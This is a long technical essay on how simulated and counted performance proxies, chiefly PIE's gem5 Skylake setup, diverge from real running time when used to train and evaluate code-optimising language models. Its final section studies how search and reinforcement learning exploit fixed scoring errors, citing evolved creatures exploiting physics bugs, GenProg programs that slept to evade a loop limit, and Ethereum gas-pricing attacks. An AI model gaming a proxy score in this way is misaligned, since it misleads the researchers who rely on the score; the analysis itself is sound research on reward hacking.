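The cycle counts are illustrative, but the cache sizes are realistic. Intel's Skylake processors have 32 KB first-level data caches, and many newer Intel processors have 48 KB.

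If the program spends nearly all its time on this step, the faster version on each processor saves at least the 10% of running time that PIE requires for a training pair. Ye and colleagues order everyone's solutions to a problem by running time, so their method would put these two programs in opposite orders on the two processors. A model trained on the resulting pairs would learn either to remove such tables or to add them, depending on which processor the running times came from.

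Other parts of the processor can have the same effect. Dutilleul and colleagues use their simulator, Gus, for sensitivity analysis, changing one resource at a time to see whether the program speeds up. They tested a small numerical loop on a simulated Skylake and found that only the two ports for reading memory limited its speed. The loop contains ten reads, so it needs at least five cycles per pass. A third port would lower that minimum to 3.3 cycles. With three ports, removing some of the reads would probably save less time, because another part of the processor would soon limit the loop's speed.

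### The Skylake settings behind PIE

Shypula and colleagues used the "Verbatim" Skylake configuration from a public repository kept by the UC Davis Computer Architecture Research Group (darchr). They distribute gem5 already configured with these settings, so other researchers can score programs on the same simulated processor.

darchr's *gem5 skylake config* defines three versions of the processor. UnCalibCPU follows the published documentation for Skylake. CalibCPU changes some of those values to compensate for features that gem5 lacks, and MaxCPU has the widest pipeline and the shortest delays. The repository's description does not use the name "Verbatim", but it fits UnCalibCPU best.

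| Setting | UnCalibCPU | CalibCPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline width | 4 | 7 |
| Units for simple integer operations | 4 | 7 |
| Integer multiplication | 4 cycles | 2 cycles |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 4 cycles | 2 cycles |
| Vector multiplication | 5 cycles | 4 cycles |

The calibrated version has a wider pipeline because a real Skylake can fuse some pairs of operations into single operations, which gem5 cannot do. Both versions have a 32 KB first-level cache, a 1 MB second-level cache and a 19.5 MB third-level cache. In both, the instruction cache responds in one cycle instead of the real four, to make up for the missing micro-op cache, so even the version based on documentation seems to include some tuning.

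The two versions can rank programs differently by speed. Suppose a program can either multiply two integers or get the same result from three simple operations, each of which needs the previous result and takes one cycle. The multiplication takes 4 cycles on UnCalibCPU and 2 on CalibCPU, so the three operations are faster on UnCalibCPU but slower on CalibCPU. On a real Skylake, an ordinary integer multiplication takes 3 cycles, so the two methods would take the same time.

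CalibCPU may predict total running times better without scoring edits better. Fusion speeds up only certain pairs of instructions, while a wider pipeline speeds up any program with enough independent work, so CalibCPU could overestimate the benefit of edits that create more independent work.

PIE's results also depend slightly on the computer that runs gem5. The software stops each simulation after two minutes of real time, so a program near this limit may finish on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Shypula and colleagues expect this to affect heavily optimised programs less, because these take less time to simulate.

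### What the simulated Skylake leaves out

Dutilleul and colleagues found that gem5 has no micro-op cache, that its micro-operations are imprecise, and that the version they tested did not support x86 vector instructions beyond SSE. Changing the settings cannot fully make up for these gaps, and each could favour some kinds of edit over others.

The missing micro-op cache affects loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body several times so that the program jumps back less often. On a real processor, too much unrolling can make a loop too big for the micro-op cache, so the processor must decode its instructions again on every pass. gem5 does not simulate this slowdown, so it may overestimate the benefit of heavy unrolling. The imprecise micro-operations affect edits that replace one kind of instruction with another, because gem5 may overestimate the time one takes and underestimate the other.

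Simulating a processor that lacks newer vector instructions can hide the advantage of simple loops. Suppose that in gem5, a plain loop over an array takes 10 milliseconds with SSE, which handles four 32-bit numbers at once, and a more complicated version that cannot use vector instructions takes 8 milliseconds. AVX2 handles eight such numbers at once. On a processor that supports it, the plain loop could take about 5 milliseconds, making it the faster version, if the programmer tells the compiler to use AVX2 and the data arrives fast enough.

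Dutilleul and colleagues also point out that describing a new processor in gem5 takes so much work that researchers often simulate a different one in its place. Researchers who use PIE's Skylake to judge code for newer or non-Intel processors do the same.

### Twenty pairs on a real processor

Ye and colleagues compared gem5's speedups with measurements on a server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8468 processors. They randomly chose 20 pairs of slow and fast programs from PIE's test set, compiled them as they had for gem5, and averaged ten runs of each program.

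| Type of change | Speedup in gem5 | Speedup on the Xeon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 15.4× | 12.8× | −16.9% |
| Greedy method | 12.2× | 10.3× | −15.6% |
| Dynamic programming | 8.5× | 7.1× | −16.5% |
| Data structure | 5.1× | 6.2× | +21.6% |
| Cache use | 3.3× | 2.8× | −15.2% |
| Memory access | 2.1× | 1.9× | −9.5% |
| Loop unrolling | 1.8× | 1.5× | −16.7% |
| Average | 6.9× | 6.1× | −11.6% |

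Every type of change that helped in gem5 also helped on the Xeon, and the seven types ranked in the same order on both. The correlation between simulated and measured speedups was 0.89. It would be 0.99 if calculated from the seven averages in the table, so the individual pairs probably varied more than the averages suggest.

Ye and colleagues attribute the lower speedups on hardware to details of modern Xeons that gem5 cannot simulate. The time each program takes to start could also reduce the measured speedup, but it does not explain all the results well. Start-up time would have to equal 1.4% of the slow program's running time to reduce a speedup from 15.4× to 12.8×, but 33% to reduce one from 1.8× to 1.5×.

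The Xeon's larger cache may explain why the data-structure changes did better there. The Xeon has 2 MB of second-level cache per core, and the simulated Skylake has 1 MB. One of Ye and colleagues' training examples replaces a nested loop with a hash table that has 200,003 slots. At 8 bytes per slot, the table takes up 1.6 MB and fits in the Xeon's second-level cache but not in the simulated one. This program may not have been among the 20, but other new data structures could benefit in the same way.

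The twenty pairs cover seven types, so each type has only about three. Most of the speedups were also large. The average in gem5 was almost twice the average for human edits across PIE's test set, and no type averaged less than 1.8×. The results are therefore weak evidence about edits near the 10% threshold. If the speedups from those edits were also 15% smaller on hardware, a 1.10× speedup in gem5 would become a slowdown, at 0.94×. Because PIE includes only edits that made programs faster in gem5, the comparison could not find edits that help only on hardware.

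The Xeon is also a newer design than Skylake, so the differences in the table combine gem5's errors with real differences between the two processors. Measurements on a single machine cannot separate the two, but timing the same pairs on a real Skylake as well would help.

In gem5, CodeLlama 13B did much better when trained on PIE with speed tags than without them, but the untagged version did better when the WEDGE project timed such models on real hardware. The reason may be WEDGE's different tests or the fixed overhead in its timings, not the simulated processor. Still, a ranking of training methods in gem5 may not hold on real hardware.

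### Why better algorithms should transfer

An edit can reduce the number of steps in a program, the average cost of each step, or both:

speedup = (old steps ÷ new steps) × (old cost per step ÷ new cost per step)

For a given input, the processor affects the time per step but not the number of steps. In the table-lookup example, both versions take the same number of steps, so the speedup depends entirely on the time per step. When the cache gets bigger, the speedup falls by a third, from 1.20× to 0.80×. An algorithm that is 15 times as fast would still be 10 times as fast after losing a third of its speedup.

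Algorithmic improvements should therefore still make code faster on other processors, even if they lose as large a share of their speedup as small edits do. Ye and colleagues' measurements fit this: excluding data-structure changes, global changes lost 15.6% to 16.9% of their speedup and local changes lost 9.5% to 16.7%. The large speedups remained after these losses because they were large to begin with, and the measurements do not show that algorithmic changes lose a smaller share.

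Two edits by PIE's best model illustrate the difference. In one, the original program searched a million pairs of numbers for a solution to an equation. The new version uses a property of remainders to search with only *B* checks, where *B* is one of the inputs. If *B* is 100, that is 10,000 times fewer checks, and no realistic difference between processors could outweigh that reduction. In the other edit, the model split a loop in two to avoid checking on every pass whether it had reached the last number. The check has the same result every time until the end, so a processor with good branch prediction can do it in almost no time.

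A large speedup can still fail to transfer to another processor if it depends on something that processor lacks. In *PerfReasoning*, Zhao, Sankaralingam and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models compare plans for running the same calculation on a simulated accelerator, a chip specialised for operations such as matrix multiplication. In one example, two plans multiply the same pair of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The first accesses main memory about 121 times less often, but it needs space for 541,184 values in the chip's buffer, compared with 34,832 for the second. At one byte per value, a chip with a 256 KB buffer could use only the second plan.

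### RISC-V simulations and real chips

Experiments with RISC-V processors show that simulated performance can carry over unevenly to real chips. In *Bridging Simulation and Silicon*, Barai, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025) used FireSim, which runs a processor's design on reprogrammable chips instead of simulating it in software. They adjusted open-source processor designs to match two commercial computers, the small Banana Pi board and the MILK-V Pioneer desktop, using 39 microbenchmarks. Then they ran larger programs on the simulated and real machines. The table gives running times in seconds for single-process runs of UME, which works with irregular three-dimensional grids, and of two tests from LAMMPS, which simulates the movement of atoms.

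| Program | Banana Pi, real | Banana Pi, simulated | MILK-V, real | MILK-V, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UME | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| LAMMPS, Lennard-Jones | 13 | 55 | 4 | 21 |
| LAMMPS, Chain | 9 | 28 | 4 | 13 |

The simulated Banana Pi took 1.4 times as long as the real board for UME but 4.2 times as long for Lennard-Jones. On the real MILK-V, the two LAMMPS tests took the same time to the nearest second, but in simulation one took 60% longer than the other. Some of the gap between simulated and real times may come from the compiler, because the group used an older version of gcc for the simulations.

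The simulation was much more accurate for calculation than for memory access. A test consisting almost entirely of calculation ran at nearly the same speed on the simulated and real MILK-V. Microbenchmarks that wait for main memory reached only 28–43% of the real speed, mainly because FireSim could simulate only an older type of memory. At those speeds, a read that takes 100 cycles on the real machine would take about 230–360 in simulation. An optimiser using this simulation would choose a 150-cycle calculation over the read, although the read is faster on the real machine.

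Barai and colleagues also found that compensating for one missing feature can distort others. The Banana Pi can start two instructions per cycle, but the simulated design can start only one, so they doubled the simulated clock frequency. This brought most calculation tests closer to the real board but also made the caches faster. A benchmark that depends heavily on caches and memory then ran faster in simulation than on the board. CalibCPU's wider pipeline could cause similar errors.

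These experiments compare different programs rather than edits to one program, and they use FireSim instead of gem5. But they suggest that a saving in calculation will transfer more reliably than one that depends on memory. This distinction also applies to algorithms, since many of the faster ones store results in a large table to avoid recalculating them.

### Training on one processor and testing on others

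Researchers would need to test a PIE-trained model's output on other processors to find out whether the model has learned optimisations that suit only the simulated Skylake. Shypula and colleagues point out that gem5 can also simulate ARM and RISC-V processors, so researchers could do much of this testing without extra hardware.

Before training any model, researchers could time PIE's existing pairs again on a second configuration, such as CalibCPU or the Haswell model that Akram and Sawalha calibrated, and count how many pairs no longer meet the 10% threshold or change order. If hardly any do, the choice of configuration can have little effect on the training data.

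The full experiment would train two copies of the same model, model A on pairs chosen with configuration A and model B on pairs chosen with configuration B. Both models would then rewrite the same unseen programs, and researchers would time every rewrite on both configurations, on a third configuration and on several real processors from different manufacturers. If each model did best on its own configuration, it would have learned something specific to that configuration. If model A beat model B on every simulated processor but not on the real ones, the likely cause would be an error that all the configurations share, such as the missing micro-op cache.

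The results should separate new algorithms from constant-factor improvements, because a few very large speedups could hide many small edits that fail to transfer. Sensitivity analysis could help find the simulator setting responsible for those failures. In the table-lookup example, enlarging only the first-level cache would reverse the result.

Models fine-tuned on PIE may be fairly general, because they learn from human edits that gem5 only helped to select. A model rewarded directly for low cycle counts in gem5, or a search that tries dozens of versions and keeps the one with the fewest cycles, has more opportunity to fit code to the simulated processor, so the experiment should include both.

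The main obstacle is simulation time. In *Improving the Speed of Evaluation*, a note in PIE's code repository, Alex Shypula warns that running the full test set can take many days. With 978 programs and about 104 tests each, one configuration would take about 141 days on a single processor core if every simulation ran for the full two minutes. Shypula suggests using one program pair per problem and fewer tests. With 41 programs and five tests each, the maximum would be about seven hours per configuration.

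Training on a single simulated design is still common in newer work. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to compare plans for their simulated accelerator, which raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 70.0%. Their benchmark uses one fixed chip design, and its correct answers come from a mathematical model of that chip. They leave other designs and checks on real hardware to future work.

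## Work that the count does not include

Timing programs on a second simulated processor can reveal edits that suit only the first, but not work that gem5 leaves out of the simulated time on both. Every proxy leaves out some work. This differs from giving work the wrong weight, because a division that counts the same as an addition still adds something to the score, while omitted work takes real time and adds nothing.

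The table shows what four proxies count: the user-mode instruction count from `perf stat`, Cachegrind's instruction count, gem5's simulated time in system-call emulation mode, and a sum of instruction latencies like STOKE's.

| Kind of work | User-mode count | Cachegrind | gem5, system-call emulation | Latency sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system's kernel | No | No | No | No |
| Waiting for a disk or network | No | No | No | No |
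| The program's other threads | Yes, added up | Yes, added up | Yes, in parallel | No |
| Processes the program starts | Yes, added up | Not by default | Yes, if each has its own core | No |
| Processes already running | No | No | No | No |
| GPUs and other accelerators | No | No | Only with a separate GPU model | No |
| Work done by the compiler | No | No | No | No |
| Work outside the measured region | No | No | No | No |

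The latency sum leaves out the most work because it covers only the instructions in the code that the optimiser is rewriting. If that code calls a library function or the kernel, the sum includes the call instruction but not the work that the function or kernel does. This matters little for STOKE, which rewrites short sequences that mostly calculate with registers and memory.

### The operating system's kernel

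The kernel's work on a system call takes processor time like any other work, and each proxy leaves it out for a different reason.

Hardware counters can include kernel instructions, but developers usually exclude them to keep the count steady. Cachegrind cannot count them, because Valgrind passes system calls to the real kernel, which runs outside the simulation.

gem5's emulation mode also relies on the computer that runs the simulation, known as the host. It intercepts each system call and handles it there, as *Introducing Instruction-Accurate Simulators for Performance Estimation of Autotuning Workloads* (2025) explains, so the simulated clock does not move.

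The kernel also does work that a program never explicitly requests. When a program first touches a page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, it triggers a page fault, and the kernel finds a free page and fills it with zeros. A 400-megabyte array has about 98,000 pages. If the kernel takes half a microsecond for each, the program takes about 49 milliseconds longer. Weaver and colleagues found that each page fault adds one instruction to the user-mode count, so the count rises by only about 98,000 instructions, which a 3 GHz processor can execute in about 0.03 milliseconds.

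*FASE* (2025), which describes a way to emulate system calls for processor designs running on reprogrammable chips, states that timing accuracy depends on how much of its time a program spends in user mode. Leaving out operating-system work therefore affects programs that spend much of their time coordinating threads, as well as those that mainly read and write files. *Anatomy of the gem5 Simulator* (2025) used only full-system mode because that mode is closer to real hardware.

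### A file-reading program

Suppose, using invented figures, that a program reads a 51.2-megabyte file already in memory and does a short calculation on each byte. One version asks the kernel for 512 bytes at a time and makes 100,000 system calls, while another asks for 51,200 bytes at a time and makes 1,000. For each call, the program executes 20 instructions of its own, and the kernel runs for one microsecond plus the time it takes to copy the data.

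| | Small reads | Large reads |
|---|---|---|
| User-mode instructions | 502.00 million | 500.02 million |
| Time in the program's own code | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Kernel time for handling calls | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Kernel time for copying data | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Wall-clock time | 260 ms | 161 ms |

The second version takes 38% less time, but its instruction count is only 0.4% lower. Cachegrind would give nearly the same counts. gem5 would report about 150 milliseconds for both versions in emulation mode, but in full-system mode it would include the kernel's work and show most of the improvement.

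An optimiser that uses the user-mode count could still choose the second version, because that version's count is slightly lower. But it would rank the edit no higher than any other 0.4% saving, and would reject it if larger reads required a few million extra instructions elsewhere in the program.

### Waiting for a disk or network

If the file is not already in memory, the program also has to wait for the disk. The kernel normally suspends the program while it waits and runs another. The suspended program executes no instructions, so its instruction count is the same whether the disk takes a millisecond or a second. In gem5's emulation mode, the host fetches the data while the simulated clock is stopped.

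Some programs wait by repeatedly checking whether the data has arrived. Each check executes instructions, so a longer wait produces a higher count. The count also becomes less repeatable, because it depends on how quickly the disk or network responds.

Tool developers generally avoid such programs because of this gap. Python Speed's guide to Cachegrind excludes software limited by disk access, and Gungraun's *Introduction* advises against benchmarks that depend on the timing of a network or file system.

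### When uncounted work changes the ranking

Suppose a program spends *C* milliseconds on counted work and *U* on uncounted work, one after the other. Even if the proxy measures *C* perfectly, it gives the wrong speedup:

speedup by proxy = *C*old ÷ *C*new

real speedup = (*C*old + *U*old) ÷ (*C*new + *U*new)

The next table applies these formulas to two edits of a program with 100 milliseconds of each kind of work.

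| Edit | Counted work | Uncounted work | Speedup by proxy | Real speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster calculation | 100 → 50 ms | 100 → 100 ms | 2.00× | 1.33× |
| Less calculation, more file access | 100 → 90 ms | 100 → 150 ms | 1.11× | 0.83× |

The first edit leaves the uncounted work unchanged, so the proxy exaggerates the speedup but still identifies the faster version, however large the uncounted part is. This is enough for a search that only needs to pick the faster of two versions. For a benchmark that reports the size of the speedup, the error is negligible only if the uncounted work is also a small part of the total.

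The second edit adds more uncounted work than it removes counted work, so the slower version scores better on the proxy. To judge whether a gap matters, a researcher therefore needs to know both how much work is uncounted and whether the edits can change it.

### Other processes and threads

`perf stat` includes instructions from the threads and processes that a program starts. Valgrind's Cachegrind tool also includes a program's threads, but by default it does not follow new processes. If a script starts a separate compression program, Cachegrind counts the script's instructions and leaves out the compression program's. Gungraun turns on the option to follow new processes, but users usually need to change other settings before it reports their counts.

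None of the four proxies counts the work of a process that was already running, such as a database server. A program that has the database sort its results, instead of sorting them itself, will have a lower instruction count. The count excludes the server's sorting, so it does not show whether the program is also faster. This omission does not matter for programs that do all their own work, as contest solutions normally do.

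In emulation mode, gem5 has no operating system to share a processor core between threads, so each thread needs its own simulated core. The same applies to separate programs, and *gem5 syscall emulation multiple executables*, part of a guide to running gem5, describes how each one starts on the next free core. The cores share one simulated clock, so two threads that each compute for 10 milliseconds can both finish after 10 milliseconds of simulated time. An instruction count adds up the instructions from both threads, as if one had run after the other.

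### A faster program with a higher count

Adding up counts across threads can also make a real improvement look like a loss. In *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?*, Tratt describes a file search that took about 7% less time but executed about 5% more instructions when one thread loaded files and another searched them. The saving of 0.2 seconds was far larger than the measurement error of about 0.01 seconds.

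Tratt found a much larger difference with the search tool ripgrep on a 36-core server. Going from one thread to 36 made ripgrep about 8.5 times as fast but increased the instruction count by about 2%.

| Program | Threads | Speedup by clock | Speedup by instruction count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tratt's search program | 1 → 2 | 1.08× | 0.95× |
| ripgrep | 1 → 36 | 8.5× | 0.98× |

An optimiser guided by the count would reject both changes. It would miss a 7% reduction in running time from the first, which might seem acceptable in return for a stable score. By rejecting the second, it would keep a program that takes more than eight times as long to run as the changed version.

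gem5's emulation mode would probably give a mixed result for Tratt's program. With two simulated cores, it could show the time saved by loading and searching at once, but only for the part of loading that happens in the program's own code. It would show no benefit from searching during a wait for the disk, because that wait takes no simulated time in either version.

The total count is a reasonable guide if both versions divide their work between threads in the same way. It is also useful on a server whose cores are all busy, where extra instructions take time away from other programs. But it cannot be used to score an optimiser whose task is to make code parallel. In *HPC-Bench*, Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave language models that task and measured real time. When the code ran with 16 threads, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had about a one-in-four chance, in three attempts, of producing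 a correct version 1.5 times as fast as the original. If such a speedup came entirely from running the same work in parallel, the instruction count would not fall.

### GPUs and other accelerators

A program that uses a graphics processor (GPU) prepares the data, sends the GPU a list of commands and waits for the result. The main processor's counters include the instructions that prepare the commands but not those that the GPU executes. Cachegrind also omits the GPU's instructions because it simulates only the main processor.

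Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with the standard algorithm takes about 69 billion multiplications. If a program moves this work to a GPU, its CPU instruction count excludes nearly all of them. The program will probably also run much faster. But a good GPU version and one that takes ten times as long may have almost the same count, so an optimiser cannot use the count to choose between them.

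gem5 can simulate some GPUs, and their work then takes simulated time. This requires a special version of the simulator and a different script, according to the instructions for gem5's *gcn3-gpu dockerfile*. The model represents one family of AMD designs, so it would not show how fast a program runs on an Nvidia GPU. Cui and colleagues timed their 22 GPU tasks on a real Nvidia A100 instead. For programs that have no access to a GPU, including those in PIE, the gap makes no difference.

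### Compile time and the measured region

A compiler can do part of a program's work in advance if the inputs are fixed in the source code. For example, it can calculate a table of prime numbers and store it in the compiled program, so the program only has to look them up when it runs. None of the four proxies includes the time the compiler spends on this work, and neither does wall-clock time if timing starts when the program does.

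Whether the omission matters depends on how often the program runs. If the table adds two seconds to compilation and saves 10 milliseconds per run, it saves time overall only if the program runs more than 200 times. A widely used program easily exceeds that, but a script that someone compiles and runs once takes longer in total.

Gungraun recommends passing a benchmark's inputs and outputs through `black_box`, a Rust function that discourages the compiler from treating the inputs as fixed or the results as unused. Otherwise, the compiler may remove the calculation that the benchmark is meant to measure.

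Developers also leave work out deliberately by measuring only part of a program. In a Gungraun benchmark, they can prepare the test data in a separate setup function, so that this preparation is not counted as part of the function they are testing. Cui and colleagues likewise base their main score on the running time of a marked section of each program, and avoid sections that mainly print, access files or set up data.

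The speedup then describes the section and not the whole program. If a function takes 60% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the program as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) = 1.43×

Leaving work outside the marked section out of the count does not affect the ranking of two versions if the rest of the program stays the same. Cui and colleagues let the models rewrite only the marked section, which makes it harder to move work out of it, and they also record the running time of the whole program. The comparison is less reliable if an edit can move work out of the measured function, for example by building a lookup table during setup that the function then uses. The total running time would show whether the table saved time overall.

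### Which gem5 mode PIE used

How PIE counts input and output depends on whether gem5 simulated an operating system. About a quarter of the changes that Shypula and colleagues examined were to input and output, so this difference could affect many of PIE's speedups.

The published descriptions do not make clear which mode Shypula and colleagues used. They write that they used the "gem5 full system simulator", which sounds like full-system mode. But Lowe-Power and colleagues call gem5 as a whole a full-system simulator, although it also has another mode. The main guide in Shypula and colleagues' code repository describes a ready-made simulation environment with a Skylake processor and does not name a mode. The Skylake configuration from darchr includes a script for each mode.

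PIE seems more likely to have used gem5's system-call emulation than its full-system mode. PIE needed more than 42 million simulations of small, separate programs, and emulation mode can start each one directly. Full-system mode would have to boot Linux first, which takes far more instructions than gem5's detailed model can simulate within PIE's two-minute limit. This isn't proof, because gem5 can save the state of a simulated computer after booting and reuse it for each program. But darchr's full-system script is for the SPEC benchmarks, so the emulation script would have been easier to adapt.

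If PIE did use emulation mode, its score includes only part of the saving from some input and output edits. The most common edit replaces C++'s `cin` and `cout` with C's `scanf` and `printf`. By default, `cin` does extra work in the C++ library to stay synchronised with C's input functions, but both usually read equally large blocks of data from the kernel. Most of the time saved on input is therefore in library code, which gem5 counts in either mode.

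C++ programmers often end a line with `endl`, which also sends the text to the kernel immediately. If they use an ordinary newline instead, the library can usually collect many lines and send them in one system call. The count in emulation mode would reflect the library instructions this change saves, but not the kernel time it saves.

Suppose a program spends 4 milliseconds in its own code and libraries and 2 in the kernel. The table compares two possible edits, again with invented times.

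| Edit | Own code and libraries | Kernel | Speedup in emulation mode | Speedup with kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reading of numbers | 4 → 2 ms | 2 → 2 ms | 2.00× | 1.50× |
| Fewer output calls | 4 → 3.8 ms | 2 → 0.5 ms | 1.05× | 1.40× |

In emulation mode, the first improvement appears larger than it is and the second barely appears. The second edit would fall below PIE's 10% threshold, so it would not become a training pair, and a model that made it would not be credited with an optimisation. PIE's speedups could be too high for some edits to input and output and too low for others, and the share of such edits does not show which error is more common.

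The same uncertainty affects later work that uses PIE's environment. Kim and colleagues' ECO paper, for example, links to the same prebuilt version of gem5 and does not name a mode either. Anyone with access to that version could check the mode with one short run, because the settings file that gem5 writes for each simulation records whether it used full-system mode.

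## What search and training exploit in a deterministic score

An error in a proxy does more harm when an optimiser uses the proxy to choose between programs. A search keeps the candidate with the best score, so it favours programs whose scores make them look faster than they are. This happens with both timing noise and deterministic scores, but scoring the chosen program again removes only the false gain from noise.

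### Lucky timings and lasting errors

Suppose a language model writes eight versions of a program that all take the same time, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the eight timings is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean. The version with that timing therefore appears to take about 7% less time (1.42 × 5%), but its expected advantage is zero if someone times it again.

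Now suppose a simulator's errors are the same size but fixed for each program. For example, the simulator may underestimate the cycles taken by an instruction that one version uses heavily. The best version again appears about 7% faster, and every rerun gives the same result. Averaging 25 simulations therefore wouldn't reduce the false gain, whereas averaging 25 timings would cut the random error to 1% and the false gain to 1.4%.

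The false gain grows with the number of candidates, even if all of them are equally fast:

| Candidates | False gain of the best, with 5% error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% |

At STOKE's rate of about 15,000 rewrites per second, a search reaches a million candidates in just over a minute. The figures also assume that very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. Proxies can have much larger errors for a few unusual programs, as llvm-mca did for a shift by zero places on a Ryzen processor.

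Candidates usually differ in real speed too, so part of the apparent gain is genuine. If real running times have a standard deviation of *s*, and the proxy's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of *e*, then for normal distributions:

genuine share of the gain = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

The next table applies this to the best of eight candidates, again with a 5% error.

| Variation in real running time | Apparent gain | Genuine gain |
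|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 27.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the proxy score reflects a real speedup when candidates use different algorithms, but most of it does not when they differ only in small details. Even then, choosing by the proxy is slightly better than choosing at random, unless its errors favour slower programs strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in speed. Instruction counts can err in this way when work is split between threads, which can reduce running time while raising the count.

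Reinforcement learning amplifies a fixed error in the score because the error rewards the same coding pattern at every update. Random timing errors also reward or penalise harmless patterns, but these effects roughly cancel out over many updates. Suppose 1% of a model's programs use a construct that the proxy scores as faster than it is, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.1. After 50 rounds, 54% of the programs use the construct, and after 100 rounds, 99% do, even if it makes none of them faster.

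A deterministic score also makes small errors easier to exploit. With 5% timing noise, an optimiser would need about 20,000 timings of each of two programs to detect a 0.1% difference with reasonable confidence. With an instruction count, it needs one run of each. That precision lets SQLite's developers keep tiny savings, but it also lets a search collect tiny savings that exist only in the count. Hundreds of these could add up to a large improvement in the score without reducing running time.

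### Flaws in simulated physics

Researchers in evolutionary computation met this problem long before anyone trained language models to optimise code. Their programs copy the best-scoring designs with random changes, score the copies and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field, including several in which evolved designs exploited errors in a physics simulator.

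Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that calculated motion in small steps. This worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the robots drift quickly across the surface.

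Both errors were harmless for most designs because typical creatures seldom triggered them, so a test on such creatures might have shown the simulator to be accurate. Predictors of instruction timing have the same weakness when a superoptimiser uses them.

Correcting one error may only lead the search to exploit another. When physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best result placed every atom at the same point. They changed their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the collaboration ended. Still, the creature simulators became usable after repairs, so easy exploits can run out.

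### Programs that slept to avoid a limit

One anecdote in the collection is about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their source code. GenProg ran candidates under a limit on processor time and produced some that slept forever. A sleeping program executes no instructions, so these candidates never reached the limit.

In a list of lessons from the GenProg project's history, Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes programs that "sleep forever" to avoid tests for infinite loops. GenProg scored candidates by the number of tests they passed and checked for infinite loops only to stop runaway programs. The sleeping programs therefore evaded a safeguard and are not an example of a search reducing processor use to improve a speed score.

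A program could also lower its instruction count by sleeping. Suppose it waits 50 milliseconds for data and checks for it a million times per second, using 100 instructions per check. The wait uses 5 million instructions. If the program instead sleeps for 20 milliseconds between checks, it needs only four checks, or 400 instructions plus a few for the calls to the kernel. But it detects the data after 60 milliseconds instead of 50. An optimiser guided by the count would choose this slower version because the count excludes time spent waiting in the kernel.

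Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. GenProg had exploited several weak tests of this kind. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, GenProg passed them by making the program output nothing.

### Ethereum's price for each instruction

People can also exploit a deterministic score, and on the blockchain network Ethereum they can gain money by doing so. Thousands of computers on the network run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and must agree exactly on the results and the fees. Their measured runtimes would differ, so the network charges for work in units called gas. Perez and Livshits explain in *Broken Metre* that a program's gas cost is a base charge plus the fixed prices of the instructions it executes. The sender of a transaction pays for the gas,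 and the program stops if it exceeds its gas budget.

Gas is a real cost to the person who pays it. It is also a proxy for the time and other resources that computers use to run the program. It is calculated much like a sum of instruction latencies, with each instruction counted every time it runs.

Ethereum's EXTCODESIZE instruction looks up the size of another contract's code. This requires a slow read from storage but originally cost only 20 gas. An attacker flooded the network with transactions that executed it many times, and Ethereum's developers raised the price to 700 gas. Another attack used the SUICIDE instruction, which deletes a contract and sends its money to a chosen address, and which cost no gas at the time.

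Price changes stopped these attacks but did not make gas an accurate measure of work. In *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits replay several months of transactions and find large inconsistencies between the prices of instructions. They also find very little correlation between a program's gas cost and its use of the processor or memory, mainly because storage charges dominate the total.

The two researchers then used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to write contracts that took as much time as possible per unit of gas. After one generation, the test computer processed 1.25 million gas per second. By generation 243, it took about 93 seconds to process a block of transactions that used about 9.9 million gas. That is roughly 106,000 gas per second, so each unit of gas took almost 12 times as much computing time as after the first generation. Ethereum added a new block about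 every 13 to 15 seconds at the time, so a computer that needed 93 seconds to process one would have fallen behind.

A gas schedule can work well for ordinary programs and still fail under search, as an invented example shows. Suppose every instruction uses 20 gas, so a limit of 10 million gas allows 500,000 instructions. Most instructions take 0.1 microseconds, but one kind takes 10 microseconds and makes up 1% of the instructions in typical programs.

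| Program | Slow instructions | Running time for 10 million gas |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Chosen by a search | 100% | 5 seconds |

If typical programs all contain about the same share of slow instructions, their gas use will correlate closely with their running time. That correlation would not rule out another program that takes 50 times as long for the same gas.

The attackers on Ethereum wanted slow programs. An optimiser that minimises gas could also produce slower code, because it would replace instructions with an underpriced one whenever that saved gas, even if the new instruction took longer to run. The attacks are therefore good evidence that a search can find pricing errors. They are weaker evidence of how much those errors would slow down useful code, because an optimised program still has to do its job, which rules out most of the sequences that an attacker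 could use.

Prices can also go out of date as programs change. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, examined 3,000 blocks per day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a related network that runs the same kind of programs. Writing to storage accounted for 34.9% of the gas spent on execution on Ethereum. On Base, reading from storage accounted for 29.2% and calculation for 24.3%. Ethereum's mix moved towards calculation during the year, as the network doubled the gas allowed in each block. Heimbach and Babel argue that a single total with fixed relative prices assumes a stable mix of work, an assumption supported by neither the comparison between networks nor Ethereum's change over the year.

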